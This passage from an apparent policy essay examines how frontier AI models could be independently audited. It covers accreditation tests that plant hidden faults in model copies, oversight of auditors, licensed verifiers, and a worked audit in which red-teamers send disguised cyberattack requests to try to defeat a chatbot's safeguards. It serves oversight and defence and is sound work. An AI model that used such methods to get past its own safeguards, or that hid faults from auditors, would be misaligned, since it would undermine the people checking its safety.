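Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities. The programme would help a board or regulator exclude a firm that has never tested a frontier model. But accreditation, like other credentials, doesn't show how many faults an auditor finds.

An accreditation body could test how well auditors find faults by training a hidden fault into each of several copies of an AI model and asking the auditor to find them. The copies would run on isolated computers, whereas planting faults in a refinery would be dangerous. With ten altered copies and a pass mark of eight, an auditor who finds 90% of such faults would have a 93% chance of passing, while one who finds only half would have about a 5% chance. The body should include some unaltered copies so that an auditor can't pass by reporting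 a fault every time. It would also need new faults for every round. Even then, a good score would not prove that an auditor could find a kind of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that writes standards for auditors, examines their work and can withdraw their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports, which Illinois does not clearly require.

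The PCAOB can choose from thousands of audits, but an AI inspector would have only a handful. If five developers have one audit a year and 10% of the reports are false, back-checking all five gives a 41% chance of catching a false one in a given year. Reaching a 90% chance would take 22 reports, or more than four years of checking every audit in the industry.

The inspector therefore has to examine each audit in depth. An audit contains many steps, such as a test run, an interview or a comparison of two records. If the auditor skipped or botched 20% of the steps, repeating 11 chosen at random would give a 91% chance of finding at least one bad step. The inspector can do this in every audit, every year. But repeating steps would not reveal that the auditor had left out an important test, so the inspector also needs to run a few tests of its own.

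Repeating an audit step is in one respect easier for AI than for a polluting factory, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and its filters. If the inspector tests the copy and gets a different result, the developer can't blame changed conditions. The model's answers still vary somewhat at random, so the inspector has to run each test several times.

Inspectors with a complete list of loss-of-control incidents could also compare it with the audit reports for the same period. A report that mentioned none of the incidents would need explaining. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that there were 80 such incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

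Staffing the inspectorate would be hard. If outside evaluators employ only a few hundred people, hiring 40 inspectors would noticeably reduce the auditors' own staff, and many of the inspectors would have worked for the auditors they inspect or for the developers. Government institutes such as the UK's AISI could do some of the back-checks, but they would need a legal right of access.

### Licensed private verifiers

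A more ambitious plan would make private bodies responsible for much of the regulation. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, proposed a version in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar one. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, summarises the idea before attacking it. The government would decide what level of safety it wants and license independent verification organisations to achieve it. Developers could choose to join, and those certified by one of these organisations would get some protection from lawsuits.

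This arrangement is attractive because each side does what it is better at. Elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists work out how to measure it and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Competition between verifiers should reward those that invent better tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that separate verifiers would protect technical facts from politics. Scholl doubts this because vaccines are still politically contested despite the evidence that they are safe.

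His main objection is that verifiers would compete on speed and cost. Developers choose the verifier, so he expects verifiers to do only the minimum the government requires. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had government approval, but refusing business would have lost them market share immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away.

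Customers can push for strict standards, as people who buy a building usually want strict fire rules. Scholl thinks some AI customers would not want strict rules, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. They might even prefer developers who use a lenient verifier, since those developers' products could have fewer restrictions.

The threat of losing its licence may do little to deter a bad verifier if the government revokes licences only after bad outcomes. Suppose each of five AI developers has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. The industry would have one about every 20 years, and a bad verifier could collect fees for most of that time. Fines may not be enough either. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. If the chance of getting caught were 20%, the expected cost of a fine that size would be $149,000,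 so a verifier that earned more than that in fees would still profit on average.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal would let the verifier penalize a developer. Scholl notes that Fathom's proposal would not, so a verifier could punish a client only by giving up the income from that client. This is a serious flaw, since managers at Texas City and elsewhere failed to fix problems that auditors had reported. A verifier needs a penalty it can impose without losing the client.

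Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That is true only if verifiers can't win more work by testing better. A regulator could hold a weighted draw, in which a verifier that found nine of ten planted faults got three times as many tickets as one that found five. Verifiers would then compete to detect problems, and a reputation for leniency wouldn't win them work because developers would have no say in the choice.

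The legal protection needs even more care. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A developer that would have to pay for the whole accident saves $20 million on average, so the precaution is worth buying. If certification removed 70% of that liability, the developer would save only $6 million. It would then have no financial reason to take the precaution unless the verifier demanded it, even though society would still be better off with it.

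Liability protection can be justified if certified companies must take precautions that the threat of lawsuits would not have led them to take. That threat is a poor deterrent, for example, when a disaster would bankrupt the company. But the protection makes safety depend more on the verifier and gives developers a stronger reason to want a lenient one. A cautious legislature would introduce it last, after back-checks had shown that certificates were reliable. It could limit the protection to the hazards the audit tested, and cancel it if the developer had withheld evidence.

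Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, for auditors and researchers who test systems in good faith and follow accepted practice. Its benefit is clearer, because without it a developer could threaten to sue someone who found a real fault.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that "our safeguards prevent serious misuse". An auditor can't test this claim, because the developer hasn't defined misuse or stated how hard anyone tried to bypass the safeguards. The hypothetical audit design below covers one kind of misuse, the use of a public chatbot to attack computers. Biological misuse would need a separate criterion and different experts.

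A standards body outside the company requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 disguised requests for a cyberattack produce a working attack. Skilled attackers must also fail to find a method that works repeatedly. Both tests apply to a named version of the model and its filters, as ordinary customers use them.

The auditor sets the number of requests and the pass mark before testing starts. The table compares a small test, which allows no successful attacks in 300 requests, with a larger one, which allows at most one in 5,000.

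| True share of requests that produce an attack | Chance of passing the small test | Chance of passing the large test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 74% | 4% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 41% | Almost zero |

The small test would often pass safeguards three times worse than the limit, while the large test would almost never pass them and would still pass most safeguards that are much better than the limit.

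These figures assume that the requests are independent, but a new trick might defeat the filters every time. The auditor also hires ten specialists, who each spend 80 hours looking for such a trick. If all ten fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that a similar specialist would have less than a 26% chance of succeeding in the same time. Thousands of people may try once the product is on sale, so the auditor can't conclude that nobody will break the safeguards.

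**Evidence.** The auditor first runs the requests with the safeguards off, on isolated computers. If the model can't carry out the attacks even then, a clean result reveals nothing about the safeguards. The auditor also collects:

- a complete log of its own tests, including those it abandoned;
- proof that the tested version is the one customers use;
- a list of every other way to reach the model, such as business accounts with weaker filters;
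- a random sample of real cases in which the company detected misuse, and what it did about them;
- interviews with staff who handle misuse, whom the auditor chooses.

The developer must agree not to look at the test requests or train its model on them. Otherwise it could block those particular requests but not similar ones.

The regulator picks the lead auditor at random from accredited organisations and pays it from a levy. The lead auditor has run similar tests before, owns no shares in the developer, and may not work for the developer for two years after the audit. The team includes experienced attackers and a statistician. The team has recently found at least eight of ten weaknesses that the accreditation body planted in other systems.

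**Opinion.** If the safeguards pass, the lead auditor signs a conclusion that states the work and its limits:

> Between 1 March and 30 April we sent 5,000 disguised requests to version 4.2, and one produced a working attack. Ten specialists, working 80 hours each, found no method that worked repeatedly. In our opinion, the safeguards on ordinary customer accounts met the criterion during this period. We did not test business accounts, biological misuse or protection against theft of the model. The developer refused us access to one set of internal messages, which limits our confidence that it told us about all known weaknesses.

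This is roughly an AAL-2 conclusion. It is less reassuring than the original claim, but a reader can tell what it is based on. The limits matter because it is very hard to make such results informative outside the settings tested, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

If the safeguards fail, the full report goes to the developer's board and the regulator. The developer has to restrict the dangerous function until the auditor has tested a repair. That test must use new requests, because the developer could otherwise pass by blocking only the tricks already found.

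The audit opinion lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its filters or the tools it can use, or if anyone demonstrates a method that repeatedly defeats the safeguards. The auditor's software also sends 500 new disguised requests a week. If a fault let 1% of attacks succeed, a week's requests would have a 99% chance of revealing it. If it let 0.2% succeed, the chance would be 63% in one week and 95% within three. Any successful attack triggers a larger test, and a public register shows whether the opinion is valid, under review or lapsed.

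To allow a back-check, the developer keeps an exact copy of the audited version for a year. The oversight body sends a second team, from an organisation with different funders, to repeat a random selection of the first team's steps on the copy. The second team also spends two weeks attacking the safeguards before it sees which methods the first team tried. If it quickly finds a well-known trick that works repeatedly, the first team was probably careless. If it finds a new and difficult one, the first team may have done good work, but the audit opinion still has to be withdrawn.
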